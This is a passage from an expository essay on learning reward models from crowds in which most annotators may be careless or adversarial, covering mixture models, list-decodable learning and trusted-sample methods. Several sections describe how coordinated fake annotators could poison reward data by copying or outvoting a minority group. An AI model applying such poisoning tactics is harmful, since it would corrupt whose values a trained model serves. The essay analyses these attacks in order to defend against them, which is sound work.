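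The anonymous version also learns very little from the crowd's choices. Reversing a pick flips the sign of the difference between two clips but leaves it on the same line. The picks can therefore affect the directions that principal component analysis finds only through the average difference, which the analysis normally subtracts. This limits the damage random clickers can do, but it also limits what people with real values can contribute. Almost all of the method's information about values comes from the new user's own answers.

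### When the groups are known

A developer who already knows which group each annotator belongs to can concentrate on finding the careless ones. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE to do this. MACE assumes each item has one true label, so an honest member of a minority looks like a spammer wherever the groups differ. NUTMEG gives each item a separate true label for each group and each annotator a rate of carelessness, and it estimates the labels and the rates together.

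Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, split 80/20 between a majority and a minority. Each of 500 items received five binary labels. The researchers varied the share of items on which the groups truly differed from none to all, and the average rate of careless labels from 0% to 25%. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's competence, meaning how rarely they label carelessly, had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As careless labels rose from none to 25%, NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's true labels fell by only about four points on average.

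NUTMEG's results are good evidence that carelessness and group differences can be separated under favourable conditions. Two of those conditions matter a great deal for the 1,000-person project. NUTMEG is given each annotator's group, and careless labels never come close to a majority. In the project, nothing is known about 65% of annotators. If 150 of them falsely claimed to belong to group B and voted together, they could outvote its 100 real members.

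Small groups' values are hard to recover even when their members are honest. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items get no minority label, so NUTMEG has to estimate the minority's labels from similar items. In a second simulation, where 10% of labels were careless, it reached 92% accuracy for a group of 45 annotators with five labels per item. A group of 15 needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. Careless labels can also look like group differences. When the groups agreed on nearly everything, NUTMEG overestimated how often they disagreed, and spam increased the error.

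Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators in real datasets by gender, age, race or education. Labels from NUTMEG helped a language model predict how each group would rate politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that disagreement about offensiveness in this dataset didn't follow demographic lines. Grouping annotators by demographic traits therefore doesn't necessarily separate them by values.

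### Where the coin-flippers go

Without a questionnaire, the developer has to sort people by their choices. Suppose the reward models for groups A and B disagree on ten pairs, and each predicts its own members' choices with probability 0.8. An annotator sides with A on seven pairs and with B on three. Each choice multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favour of one group or the other. Three choices on each side cancel out, and the remaining four favour A over B by 4⁴ = 256 to 1.

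Of people who toss a coin for every pair, 34% will produce a split uneven enough, in one direction or the other, to place them in a group at odds of 256 to 1 or better. If the project's 650 untrusted annotators all click at random, about 223 of them will join a group at those odds or better, compared with the 250 members of Group A.

The odds mislead because they compare A only with B. A's model gives this annotator's picks just 1.7 times the probability that a coin would. The natural remedy is a noise component, an extra group whose members choose each answer with probability 0.5. Using the project's shares of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65, the relative weights are

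A: 0.25 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.00042

B: 0.10 × 0.2⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.0000007

careless: 0.65 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00063

The same annotator now has a 0.60 probability of being careless and a 0.40 probability of belonging to group A. If the algorithm puts each annotator in their most likely category, an annotator needs to side with a group on at least eight of the ten pairs to count as a member.

The table shows the expected effect on the whole project, assuming the algorithm already models both groups well. The last two rows give the rewards after refitting on the new prompt, where 90% of group A prefer answer 1 and 90% of group B prefer answer 2. A positive gap favours answer 1.

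| | No noise component | Noise component |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A sorted into A | 245 of 250 | 169 of 250 |
| Members of B sorted into B | 98 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Coin-flippers sorted into each group | 325 | 36 |
| Reward gap for A (should be 2.20) | 0.71 | 1.59 |
| Reward gap for B (should be −2.20) | −0.35 | −1.17 |

Even without a noise component, fitting separate rewards recovers the direction of group B's preference, which a single pooled reward hides. Adding the noise component brings both estimated gaps much closer to their true values, but it also discards about a third of each group's real members. The discarded members are those whose choices were least typical of their group, so the fitted rewards may describe a narrower set of tastes than the group has.

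Without a noise component, sorting also makes people who label at random look more consistent than they are. The algorithm assigns each of them to the model that best matches their labels, so they agree with that model on 62% of the ten pairs on average. They would agree with it on only 50% of new pairs, so it is worth holding some labels out of the sorting to check the groups.

More labels per person ease the trade-off between discarding real group members and keeping coin-flippers. With 50 contested pairs per person, the noise component would wrongly discard about 1% of group A and 3% of group B, and would keep about 1% of coin-flippers. But if the groups disagree on one pair in five, each annotator has to label 250 pairs to supply 50 contested ones, whereas Ivey and colleagues' simulated annotators labelled about 17 items each.

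Extra labels don't help people whose values match neither model. Someone from a third group might side with A on five of the ten pairs and with B on the other five, for consistent reasons that neither model captures. The method gives this person a 0.95 probability of being careless, which rises to nearly 1 with 50 pairs split the same way. Adding a third reward model could fix this, but it would also give people who label at random another group to match by chance. The third model could even end up fitting fifty contractors who let the same chatbot choose for them, since their labels are far more consistent than coin flips.

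## The case for returning a list of candidate groups

Untrusted annotators can form groups of their own, and a mixture model treats every group it fits as real. List-decodable learning instead returns several candidates and guarantees only that at least one is close to the truth.

Suppose a share w of the data comes from the group of interest and the developer assumes nothing about the rest. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable with length m and error r if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within r of the truth. The algorithm must succeed even if an adversary has seen the real data and chosen the rest to mislead it. Both m and r matter, since a list of every possible answer would always contain the right one but be useless.

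### From garbled messages to hidden groups

The idea comes from error-correcting codes. When a message arrives badly garbled, the receiver may be unable to recover the original but can still list the few messages that could have produced it. Balcan, Blum and Vempala applied this to clustering in *Clustering via Similarity Functions*, first presented in 2008. In one of their examples, an algorithm has to sort documents about tennis, soccer, theoretical computer science and AI into three clusters. It could merge the two sports or the two kinds of computer science, and both results fit the similarity scores. They propose returning both and letting a user or an expert choose.

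Their simplest algorithm draws a small random set of points for each cluster, assigns every other point to the set it most resembles, adds the resulting clustering to the list, and repeats. Eventually, a round draws each set entirely from one true cluster, and that round's clustering is nearly right. The length of the list doesn't depend on the number of data points, but it can be enormous. Suppose there are two clusters whose members are more similar to their own cluster than to the other by 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. With a 10% allowance for extra errors and a 10% chance of failure, the theorem calls for more than 10³⁷⁸ entries.

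Charikar and colleagues reduced the list to about 1/w entries, or four for a group with a 25% share and ten for a group with a 10% share. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) sketches a short proof that such a list is possible. Suppose several candidates are far apart and the data are consistent with each being a real group with a 10% share. Each candidate's region is the set of points closer to it than to any other candidate. At least half of a candidate's group must fall in its own region, so each region holds at least 5% of the data. The regions don't overlap, so there can be at most 20 candidates.

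### How an algorithm finds the candidates

Most of the theory is about estimating a group's mean. Here, each annotator is a point whose coordinates record tastes, such as how strongly they favour short or blunt answers. The members of a value group scatter around the group's mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Whether preference labels can supply such points is a separate question.

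The developer can't just return all 1,000 annotators as candidates. The list would be long, and almost every entry would be far off. Small deviations add up over 100 coordinates, so a typical member lies about ten standard deviations from the group's mean.

Charikar and colleagues explain that better results are possible because an adversary has no good way to choose fake points. Fake points that resemble the real group barely move its mean, and an algorithm can separate out those that differ a lot because they form their own cluster.

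If most of the points are real, a simple filter works. It finds the direction in which the data spread out most, discards the points furthest from the median, and repeats. But if real points are a minority, the median may lie among the fakes. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, replace the filter with a "multifilter", which in outline goes like this:

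1. Find a direction in which the points spread out much more than a single group would.
2. Look for clumps along that direction. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 annotators lie near 0, 550 lie near 20 and 100 lie in between.
3. Split the data into overlapping subsets. Here the first would hold 450 annotators and the second 650, because the 100 in between go into both. The overlap prevents the split from cutting a real group in half.
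4. Repeat this for each subset until none spreads out too much, then return the mean of each one.

If group A lies near 0, its share rises from 25% of the whole dataset to 56% of the first subset. The algorithm cannot determine which subset contains the real group, so it keeps both.

Measuring spread by variance can miss a small group. Suppose that in some direction, the 900 annotators outside group B are at 0, while group B scatters around 3. The overall variance is then 0.91, less than the 1 that a single group would produce, so step 1 does not detect group B. Yet the overall mean is 2.7 away from group B's. The average fourth power of the deviations is about 10, compared with 3 for a single bell-shaped group with a standard deviation of 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues use higher powers for this reason. This requires much more data and computing time, and they give evidence that the increase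 is hard to avoid.

*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) describes a simpler and faster approach that splits the data only at the end. The algorithm examines the roughly 1/w directions of greatest spread at once and reduces the weight of points that stand out in them. It repeats this until the data spread out little in every other direction. The weighted average is then close to the real mean except in those few directions, where basic clustering produces the candidates.

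Charikar and colleagues' method can estimate many kinds of quantities besides means. It gives every data point its own estimate and keeps the estimates fairly close together. It then tests whether an average of many other points' estimates would fit each point nearly as well as its own estimate does. If not, the point has few others like it, and the algorithm reduces its weight.

### How close the best candidate gets

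Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for a bell-shaped group making up a share w of the data, the best possible error is on the order of √ln(1/w) standard deviations. This is about 1.2 for a 25% share and 1.5 for a 10% share, each times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. More data of the same kind would not remove this error, because untrusted points can fill the space around a real group until many nearby centres fit the data equally well.

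A longer list does help, because it can include more of those nearby centres. Chen and colleagues prove that the length needed for an error of r is about

m = e^(c · ln²(1/w) / r²)

where c is a constant. The length doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, which was not known before. But r is squared in the exponent, so halving the error raises the length to roughly its fourth power. If ten candidates achieve a certain error, half that error takes about 10,000.

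### When untrusted annotators outnumber a real group

A list meant to cover one group automatically covers several. If any group with a 10% share could be the real one, the list must contain a candidate close to each such group, so a list with w set to 0.10 covers both A and B.

This has two drawbacks for the 1,000-person project. The developer has to set w low enough for group B, which makes the guarantee for group A as loose as B's. The theory also treats everyone outside a group as a possible saboteur, so when the algorithm looks for group B, the 250 members of group A raise the untrusted share from 65% to 90%.

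Ordinary clustering guarantees don't help here because they usually require real groups to be larger than the set of outliers. For instance, *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering* (2026) analyses a method that discards the points furthest from their neighbours. One of its guarantees limits the increase in the clustering objective to a factor of nine if every real cluster has at least three times as many points as there are outliers. With 650 outliers, each group would need at least 1,950 members.

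Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* and call it list-decodable mixture learning. In their model, each data point comes either from one of k real groups, with probability equal to that group's share, or from a source that an adversary controls. The adversary knows the algorithm and the real groups in full, but can only add points, not alter the real ones. The developer doesn't know what share of the data comes from each group or from the adversary, and supplies only w_min, a minimum share that every real group is assumed to reach.

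Their algorithm has an outer stage, which separates the real groups from one another, and an inner stage, which estimates a mean within each resulting set. The outer stage works as follows:

1. Run a standard list-decoding algorithm with w set to w_min. This gives a long list of rough candidates.
2. Draw two regions around each candidate, one three times as wide as the other.
3. Find the candidates whose wide region holds at most twice as many points as the narrow one, and take the one with the most points in its narrow region. Save the points in its wide region as a set, then remove those in its narrow region from the data.
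4. Repeat step 3 with the remaining points. If no candidate passes the test, save everything that remains as one last set.

Suppose the narrow region around one candidate holds 240 members of group A, and the wide region holds all 250 members plus 10 strays. The wide region's 260 points are well under twice 240, so the algorithm saves those 260 and removes the 240. Using two widths keeps real groups intact, because if the narrow region contains more than a tiny part of a real group, the wide region contains nearly all of it. The size comparison also limits the number of saved sets, because it ensures that the algorithm removes at least half as many points as it saves.

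The inner stage then has to estimate a mean from a saved set when the share of real data is unknown. It runs a list-decoding algorithm for each of a series of guesses at that share, from a low value up to about a third. The algorithm keeps a candidate from a guess of 20% only if nearly 20% of the set lies close to it. It also drops candidates that nearly duplicate one with a larger share. If a group makes up almost all of its set, as group A does in this example, an ordinary robust average can improve the estimate further.

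All this requires the real groups to be far enough apart. For bell-shaped groups, the distance between any two means must be at least a constant times √ln(1/w_min). This requirement doesn't apply to fake groups, which can be right next to a real one. If the real groups are too close together, the inner stage can still run on the whole dataset, but it then treats all the other real groups as untrusted and may return about as many candidates as the standard method.

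### Why two real groups need eight candidates

No algorithm can keep the list as short as the number of real groups. In the 1,000-person project, the untrusted annotators could split into six teams of 100, with 50 people left over. Each team picks its own set of values and imitates how group B's members vary around theirs. The dataset then contains one cluster of 250 people and seven of 100.

As with the mirror image of group A, nothing in the data distinguishes group B from its copies, so an algorithm that returns only seven candidates may leave out the real group. A list that is safe in every case needs at least eight entries. Dmitriev and colleagues give the general limit, where w is the share of the smallest real group:

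list length ≥ k + u/w

Here the limit is 2 + 0.65/0.10 = 8.5, or eight if we count only complete copies. Their algorithm comes close to this limit, returning a list whose length is k plus a constant times u/w_min.

The standard method would need about ten entries, so the reduction is small in this project. It is larger when most annotators belong to a big real group. If 85% of annotators are in group A, 5% are in group B and 10% are untrusted, the limit is 2 + 2 = 4 entries, while the standard method needs about 20.

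Eight candidates is also a worst case. If the 650 untrusted annotators click at random, their answers reflect no values and should form a single cluster at the point of indifference. Three candidates could then be enough, and the developer would easily recognise the indifferent one. The list would reach eight only if the untrusted annotators coordinated, or if they included six sizeable groups of sincere people whom the developer had no reason to trust.

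### What protecting group B costs group A

The error for each group depends on its relative share, which leaves out the other real groups:

relative share = w / (w + u + w_min²)

The last term covers the few members of other groups that the outer stage puts in the wrong set. For group A, the relative share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.65 + 0.01), or about 0.27. For group B, it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.65 + 0.01), or about 0.13. The error is of the order of √ln(1/relative share), which is 1.14 for A and 1.42 for B.

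The table compares this with the standard method. Errors are in standard deviations, before multiplying by unknown constants, and list lengths are also approximate.

| Method | Error for A | Error for B | List length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, w set to 0.25 | 1.18 | no guarantee | 4 |
| Standard, w set to 0.10 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 10 |
| Dmitriev and colleagues, w_min set to 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 8 |

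With the standard method, extending protection to group B loosens the guarantee for group A from 1.18 to 1.52. With the two-stage method, group A's guarantee is 1.14, about the same as if the developer had ignored group B. The difference between 1.14 and 1.18 isn't meaningful because the constants may differ between methods. One of the detailed theorems behind the result also assumes that w_min is at most 0.0001, so these numbers illustrate how the bounds scale but don't predict results for a project of this size.

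The advantage becomes clearer as group B shrinks. If group B has only 10 members and the untrusted share is 74%, the standard method's figure rises to 2.15 for both groups. The two-stage method gives 2.08 for group B but only 1.17 for group A, so protecting the small group hardly raises the large group's figure. The drawback is the length of the list, which has to be at least 2 + 74 = 76.

Each error bound also assumes that all 650 untrusted annotators cluster near the group in question. They can't all cluster near both A and B if the two groups are far apart, so at least one estimate should be better than its bound.

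Dmitriev and colleagues prove that if a real group is no larger than the untrusted share, as is true of both A and B, any algorithm must either have an error of this order or return a far longer list. The proof embeds a hard single-group problem in a mixture, so an algorithm that beat the bound for the mixture would also beat the known limit for one group.

### Tests against k-means and DBSCAN

The experiments used synthetic data because nobody knows the true group means in most real datasets. Dmitriev and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 100 coordinates each. Seven real groups each made up between 2% and 30% of the points, and their means were at least 40 standard deviations apart. The remaining 12% of points were untrusted, which was more than the smallest groups but less than the largest. In one attack, the untrusted points formed three fake clusters around the smallest group. In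 another, the three clusters lay along a line leading away from that group. In a third, the untrusted points were random noise with the same overall mean and spread as the real data.

The two-stage algorithm used the list-decoding method from *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021) as a component. Dmitriev and colleagues compared the algorithm with that method alone and with three popular clustering algorithms that have no guarantees in this setting. The first, k-means, divides the points among a fixed number of centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. The second is a version of k-means designed to resist outliers. The third, DBSCAN, finds regions where points are densely packed and ignores isolated points.

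The experiments measured each algorithm's error on the real group it estimated worst, usually the smallest, at a fixed list length. They also measured how long a list each algorithm needed to reach a given error. The two-stage algorithm beat the standard list-decoding method and both kinds of k-means, and did about as well as DBSCAN. The results were similar when the groups had more extreme members than the theory allows.

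A second experiment was closer to the 1,000-person project, because 56% of the data were untrusted. Two real groups had shares of 20% each, and a third had 4.5%. Dmitriev and colleagues lowered the minimum share given to the algorithms from 20% to 2%. As it fell, the standard method's error for a large group grew, while the two-stage algorithm's error stayed roughly constant. This matches the theory's prediction that protecting small groups need not increase the error for large ones.

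These results are encouraging but limited. Fake clusters of 4% each are a weaker attack on a group of 2% than six exact copies of it, which would have fitted into the same 12% and raised the minimum list length from ten to 13. The two-stage algorithm has seven settings, and the researchers compared about 250 combinations of them on this kind of data before the main runs. A developer who doesn't know the true groups couldn't tune it in the same way. DBSCAN also did well, which suggests that a familiar algorithm may be enough when groups are this far apart, although it has no guarantee against a cleverer adversary.

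### Eight candidates without names

The list is guaranteed to contain a good estimate for each real group, but the guarantee does not identify which candidates those are. In the worst case for the 1,000-person project, two of the eight candidates are real and six are false. A developer who picked one at random would have a one in four chance of getting a real group and a one in eight chance of getting group B.

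Cluster size also doesn't show which groups are real. The six false clusters are each exactly as large as group B, and 300 of the untrusted annotators could have coordinated to outnumber group A. Choosing the largest cluster would bring back the majority vote that the list was meant to avoid. Using every candidate isn't safe either, because if the developer applied max-min training to the whole list, the false groups would supply six of the eight reward models that the chatbot has to satisfy.

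The developer also has to choose the minimum share, which determines which groups are protected. With a minimum of 10%, the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover a sincere group of 50 people. Lowering the minimum to 5% would cover them, but the list would then need at least 15 entries.

Defenders of the approach reply that a short list is still far more informative than one wrong answer. Charikar and colleagues ask whether learning is impossible when most data are untrusted, or whether one can at least narrow the possibilities to a small set. Eight candidates are few compared with all the values a group might hold. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of eight, so a little outside information, such as a few trusted labels, can narrow the list considerably.

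A single answer can also be wrong without warning. For example, when 350 coordinated accounts outvote group A, a method based on trust values returns the reverse of what the group wants. A list would contain both group A's values and their reverse. The developer still wouldn't know which to believe, but would know that there was more than one candidate and that one of them was close to what 250 real people want.

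## The case for using a small trusted sample

A developer who has eight candidate readings of a large untrusted dataset and no way to choose between them can collect labels from a few people who certainly belong to the group of interest. Charikar and colleagues call this approach semi-verified learning, which combines untrusted data with a small trusted sample. The trusted sample can be far too small to train a reward model on, because the developer only needs it to identify the correct reading.

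Group A and its mirror image disagree on every prompt. If members of A never made mistakes, a single trusted label would be enough to choose between the two groups. If members pick their group's preferred answer 90% of the time, each trusted label multiplies the odds in favor of the group it matches by nine, so two labels that match the same group turn even odds into 81 to one.

### Choosing from a list of eight

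With eight candidates, the developer can have trusted members of group B label some random prompts, then keep the candidate that matches the most labels. If each false candidate disagrees with B on half of all prompts, and members again pick the group's preferred answer 90% of the time, the chance that a particular false candidate matches at least as many of the k trusted labels as the true one is at most 0.8^k. With seven false candidates, the chance of choosing wrongly is at most 7 × 0.8^k, which falls below 5% at 23 labels.

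A list of 76 candidates, the minimum when group B has only ten members, would need 33 labels. That is only ten more labels for a list almost ten times as long, because each extra label shrinks the chance of error by a constant factor. The number of labels therefore grows with the logarithm of the list's length. A list has about 1/w entries, so *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* puts the requirement at roughly log(1/w) trusted points.

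The constant depends on how different the candidates are. If each false candidate disagreed with B on only one prompt in ten, the same calculation would give 122 labels. But choosing the wrong candidate would matter less, and the developer could use fewer labels by asking about prompts on which the candidates disagree.

Conversely, a method that needs a few trusted labels can be used without any to produce a list of candidate answers. If three trusted labels would be enough to find group B's values, a developer with none could draw three untrusted labels at random and treat them as trusted. All three come from group B about once in 1,000 tries, so a few thousand tries would produce a list that very probably contains the right answer. Charikar and colleagues use this argument to show that a method for either problem yields a method for the other, although the list grows quickly with the number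 of labels required. If the method required ten labels instead of three, the list would need about ten billion entries.

### How small can the group be?

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) starts from a market research problem. A company has a large survey in which each customer rated a few random products, and it wants to know what full-time students think, but the survey didn't record who was a student. Meister and Valiant prove that the company can hire some students to rate a fixed number of products and use their ratings to recover students' opinions of nearly all the other products. This works even if everyone else in the survey was trying to hide what students think.

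In terms of preference labels, there are n pairs of answers, and the group prefers one answer in each pair. Every annotator labels r pairs chosen at random. A share w of annotators belong to the group, and each of their labels independently departs from the group's preference with probability p, which is less than a half. The other annotators can do anything. The developer also learns the group's true preference on a random sample of pairs. With enough annotators, recovery is possible if

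w > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

Suppose each annotator labels four pairs and members of group B make no errors. There are 2⁴ = 16 patterns of picks on any four pairs. The members of B who label those pairs all give the same pattern, and they are at least 10% of the annotators who label them, so that pattern's share is at least 10%. The average share is one sixteenth, or 6.25%. The developer can therefore rule out every pattern with a share of 6.25% or less without losing B's pattern. There is always at least one to rule out, because sixteen patterns can't all be above average.

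With three labels per annotator, there are only eight possible patterns, so the average share per pattern is 12.5%. The other annotators can then bring every pattern, including group B's, to exactly 12.5%. The data would look as if every annotator had tossed coins, whatever group B wanted. Trusted labels would still reveal group B's preferences on the pairs they cover, but they couldn't help recover anything from the larger dataset.

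Errors increase the number of labels each annotator must give, because a group member gives the right pattern only if all r labels are right, which has probability (1 − p)^r. If the error rate p is 20%, only 4.1% of annotators are certain to give the right pattern of four picks, less than the average of 6.25% across the 16 possible patterns. With five picks, the share is 3.28% and the average is 3.13%, so recovery is just possible. The table gives the minimum number of labels per annotator.

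| Errors by group members | Group A (w = 0.25) | Group B (w = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 3 | 4 |
| 20% | 3 | 5 |
| 40% | 8 | 13 |

### From ruled-out patterns to preferences

The developer still has to work out the group's preferences from the patterns that remain. As a simple example, suppose each annotator labels two pairs, and the data rule out the pattern in which the group prefers the short answer in pair 1 and the long answer in pair 2. Then if the group prefers the short answer in pair 1, it must also prefer the short answer in pair 2.

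Pair 1 has a constraint like this with every other pair. One of its two possible values must therefore settle at least half of the other pairs. Meister and Valiant call this the "optimistic" value and the other one the "pessimistic" value. Their algorithm goes like this:

1. Assume that every pair takes its pessimistic value.
2. Check this assumption against a random set of trusted labels.
3. If all the trusted labels fit, accept the pessimistic values, since nearly all of them must be right.
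4. If a trusted label doesn't fit, that pair takes its optimistic value, which settles at least half of the remaining pairs.
5. Repeat with whatever is left.

When annotators label four pairs each, the algorithm first turns the constraints on sets of four into provisional constraints on sets of three, then two, then one, assuming at each stage that the most informative pattern doesn't occur. The algorithm then uses trusted labels to find where an assumption was wrong, and works back up to the larger sets from there.

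The result can contain a few errors. For instance, if the data rule out only the pattern in which the group prefers the long answer in all four pairs, the group could still prefer the long answer in any three pairs in the dataset. The developer would have to check nearly every pair to find those three.

### A trillion annotators

For n answer pairs, the theorem requires on the order of n^r annotators, because enough people have to label each possible set of r pairs. With 1,000 answer pairs and r = 4, that is about 10¹² annotators, more than a hundred times the world's population. With the same r, a project with 1,000 annotators could cover only five or six pairs.

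Having each person label more pairs helps, but not enough. Someone who labels 50 pairs covers 230,300 sets of four pairs. There are about 41 billion such sets among 1,000 pairs, so covering each set 500 times would still take about 90 million people. Cases close to the threshold are even harder, because telling 3.28% from 3.13% with any confidence would take roughly 100,000 annotators for each set of five pairs.

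The number of trusted labels needed doesn't grow with the number of pairs, but it can still be large. The fast algorithm needs about 2^(2r) × ln(1/δ) / ε of them, ignoring constants and smaller factors, where ε is the share of errors allowed and δ is the chance of failure. With r = 4, 10% errors and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 7,700, so it would be easier to have trusted people label all 1,000 pairs. Meister and Valiant's bound for a much slower algorithm comes to about 120 labels, ignoring constants.

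The theorem is therefore mainly useful for showing what information a dataset contains. In principle, four labels per person are enough to reveal a group of 10% among any number of saboteurs, but three are not. Part of the difficulty comes from treating every pair of answers as a separate unknown. Reward modeling assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores, so labels on one pair also provide information about others.

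### Fewer people, more labels each

An earlier result needs only about as many annotators as items, but far more labels from each. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar consider a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. A share w of the raters are reliable, meaning they rank items roughly as the manager would, though some may be harsher than others. The rest may collude and may know exactly how reliable raters behave. The manager rates a random sample of items after everyone else has finished, so the unreliable raters can't adapt to those ratings.

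Any two raters will probably have rated few of the same items, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it estimates a full table of top items, with one row per rater. Reliable raters would have nearly identical rows, so the algorithm looks for a table that fits the ratings and has a simple, repetitive structure. It also limits the number of top items in each row. Otherwise, a spammer who praised half the collection would outweigh an honest rater who praised a tenth of it. Finally, the algorithm averages the rows that best match the manager's ratings.

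The guarantee requires about 1/(βw³ε⁴) labels from each rater, where β is the fraction of items the manager wants and ε is the acceptable loss of quality on a scale from 0 to 1. For group B, with β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this is 20 million labels per person, ignoring constant factors. The manager would have to rate about 1,060 items. Neither number grows with the size of the collection, so the guarantee could be useful for an enormous one, but no annotator could provide 20 million labels.

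Steinhardt and colleagues doubt that so many labels are necessary. They suggest that the requirement might be closer to ln(1/w) / (min(w, β)ε²), which would be about 2,300 labels per person in this example. Meister and Valiant leave open whether a method could work with both few labels per person and a realistic number of people.

### Removing people who fail a check

The cheapest guarantees come from assuming that one rule lies behind all the correct labels and that the developer has an algorithm that can learn this rule from clean data. This setting is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, add a crowd in which a share w of annotators are always right and the rest are arbitrary. For group B, the central idea is roughly as follows:

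1. Show an example to a random set of annotators.
2. If at least 95% of them agree, accept their label. People outside group B make up only 90% of the crowd, so a majority that large should include members of B, who are never wrong.
3. Otherwise, get a trusted label, remove everyone who disagrees with it, and start again with the remaining annotators.

Each trusted label removes at least about 5% of the crowd and no members of group B. A saboteur is removed for answering a checked example wrongly and does no harm by answering it correctly. Awasthi and colleagues prove that 2/w trusted labels are enough, which is 20 for group B, and that each annotator has to label only about a constant times 1/w examples. If the group makes up 40% of the crowd, one trusted label is enough.

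This method's weakness is that people make mistakes. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) allows members of the group to err, and the number of trusted labels still doesn't grow with the dataset. However, the members' error rate on every example must be below w/16, which is about 0.6% for group B and 1.6% for group A. If members err more often, the checks could remove them faster than they remove non-members.

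Preference labels are unlikely to meet this condition. Under the Bradley-Terry model, members of group B would err less than 0.6% of the time only on pairs with a reward gap of more than about 5. Zeng and Shen also analyse a version in which annotators mostly compare two examples instead of labelling each one, but a similar limit applies.

### Trusted samples and real reward models

Researchers have also used trusted samples with neural networks, though without such guarantees. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with 100 output heads, each of which scores answers slightly differently. A few trusted labels then determine how much weight each head gets. Each wrong prediction divides a head's weight by e (about 2.7), so one odd label cannot eliminate a good head.

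On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, a small model scored 88.4% in its original form and 87.1% with extra, equally weighted heads. One trusted label per dataset lowered the 87.1% to 86.5%, but five raised it to 88.5% and ten raised it to 89.7%. The gains are modest, and one label per dataset can be too few to produce them.

The heads also have to include something close to what the trusted people want. In a test on preferences for harmless answers, reweighting raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while retraining a model on a full dataset of such preferences gave 73.3%. Lee and colleagues note that reweighting can't recover a target that lies outside the range of the heads. List-decodable learning is meant to prevent this failure, but the heads in this test came from ordinary training.

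*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted sample to weight the training labels. The method trains a reward model, measures its error on the trusted sample, and calculates how a small change in each label's weight would have affected that error. It then adjusts the weights and repeats.

One test of this method used votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. It mixed 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users with between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary votes. The trusted sample was 3,000 votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts. The weight given to the flagged votes fell during training, and in almost all cases the method recovered the accuracy lost by including them. This is encouraging, but flagged votes never made up more than half of the data, and 3,000 trusted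 votes are many more than the few dozen in the calculations above.

Trusted labels can also serve as ordinary training data. In a separate experiment on science, mathematics and coding, Driss and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed number of trusted pairs between setting the weights and training. Using 250 pairs to set the weights and the rest for training always beat using all of them for either purpose alone.

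### Who chooses the trusted people?

Whoever picks the trusted sample determines whose values the method looks for. Steinhardt and colleagues define reliable raters as those who roughly agree with the manager, so an honest rater with different priorities counts as unreliable. The method from Driss and colleagues has a similar effect because it lowers the weight of any vote that makes the trusted sample harder to predict, whether the vote came from a bot or a person with unusual tastes.

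Developers already use different criteria to choose annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which filtered workers partly by agreement, with a 2022 Anthropic project, which chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Trusted samples drawn from these two workforces might favour different candidates from the same list.

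In the 1,000-person project, a developer who takes a trusted sample only from group A will choose A's candidate and discard the other seven, including group B's. The developer couldn't detect the mistake from the result, because the chosen reward model would predict the trusted labels well and group B would look no different from the six false groups.

A trusted group may not share one set of values. If students split 60 to 40 on most questions, the method recovers only the majority's view and treats the minority's labels as errors. If students also made up 10% of the crowd, each annotator would have to label at least 13 pairs under Meister and Valiant's formula.

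Defenders can reply that the developer can use more than one trusted sample. The untrusted labels and the list of candidates stay the same, so finding group A as well as group B takes only another 23 or so trusted labels. A mixed sample may also work if the groups' preferences are compatible. When Lee and colleagues took a tenth of their trusted labels from a mathematics dataset and the rest from one about answering harmless questions, accuracy on mathematics rose from 72.6% to 98.9%, while accuracy on the other dataset fell by less than two percentage points.

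This still finds only the groups the developer thought to sample. It may be better to recruit trusted people at random from the chatbot's users and match each person to a candidate separately. A random sample of 29 people has a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 10% of users. If each person labels 23 prompts, the developer gets 667 trusted labels. For the same chance of including someone from a group that makes up 1% of users, the developer would need 299 people and about 6,900 labels, which is still few compared with the datasets companies already collect.

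If people are recruited at random, the developer can trust the sample without knowing which group each person belongs to, but has to verify that each person is real and paying attention, which may be harder than verifying that someone is a student. Asking some questions twice would help. The developer also has to decide which population to draw from, and a sample of current users will miss people who stopped using the chatbot because it served them badly.

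## The case that many labels record no preference

Asking trusted people some questions twice can show whether they are paying attention. It can also reveal attentive, honest people whose answers change because they have no view. If members of group B have no preference between two answers, no mixture model, list or trusted sample can recover a preference.

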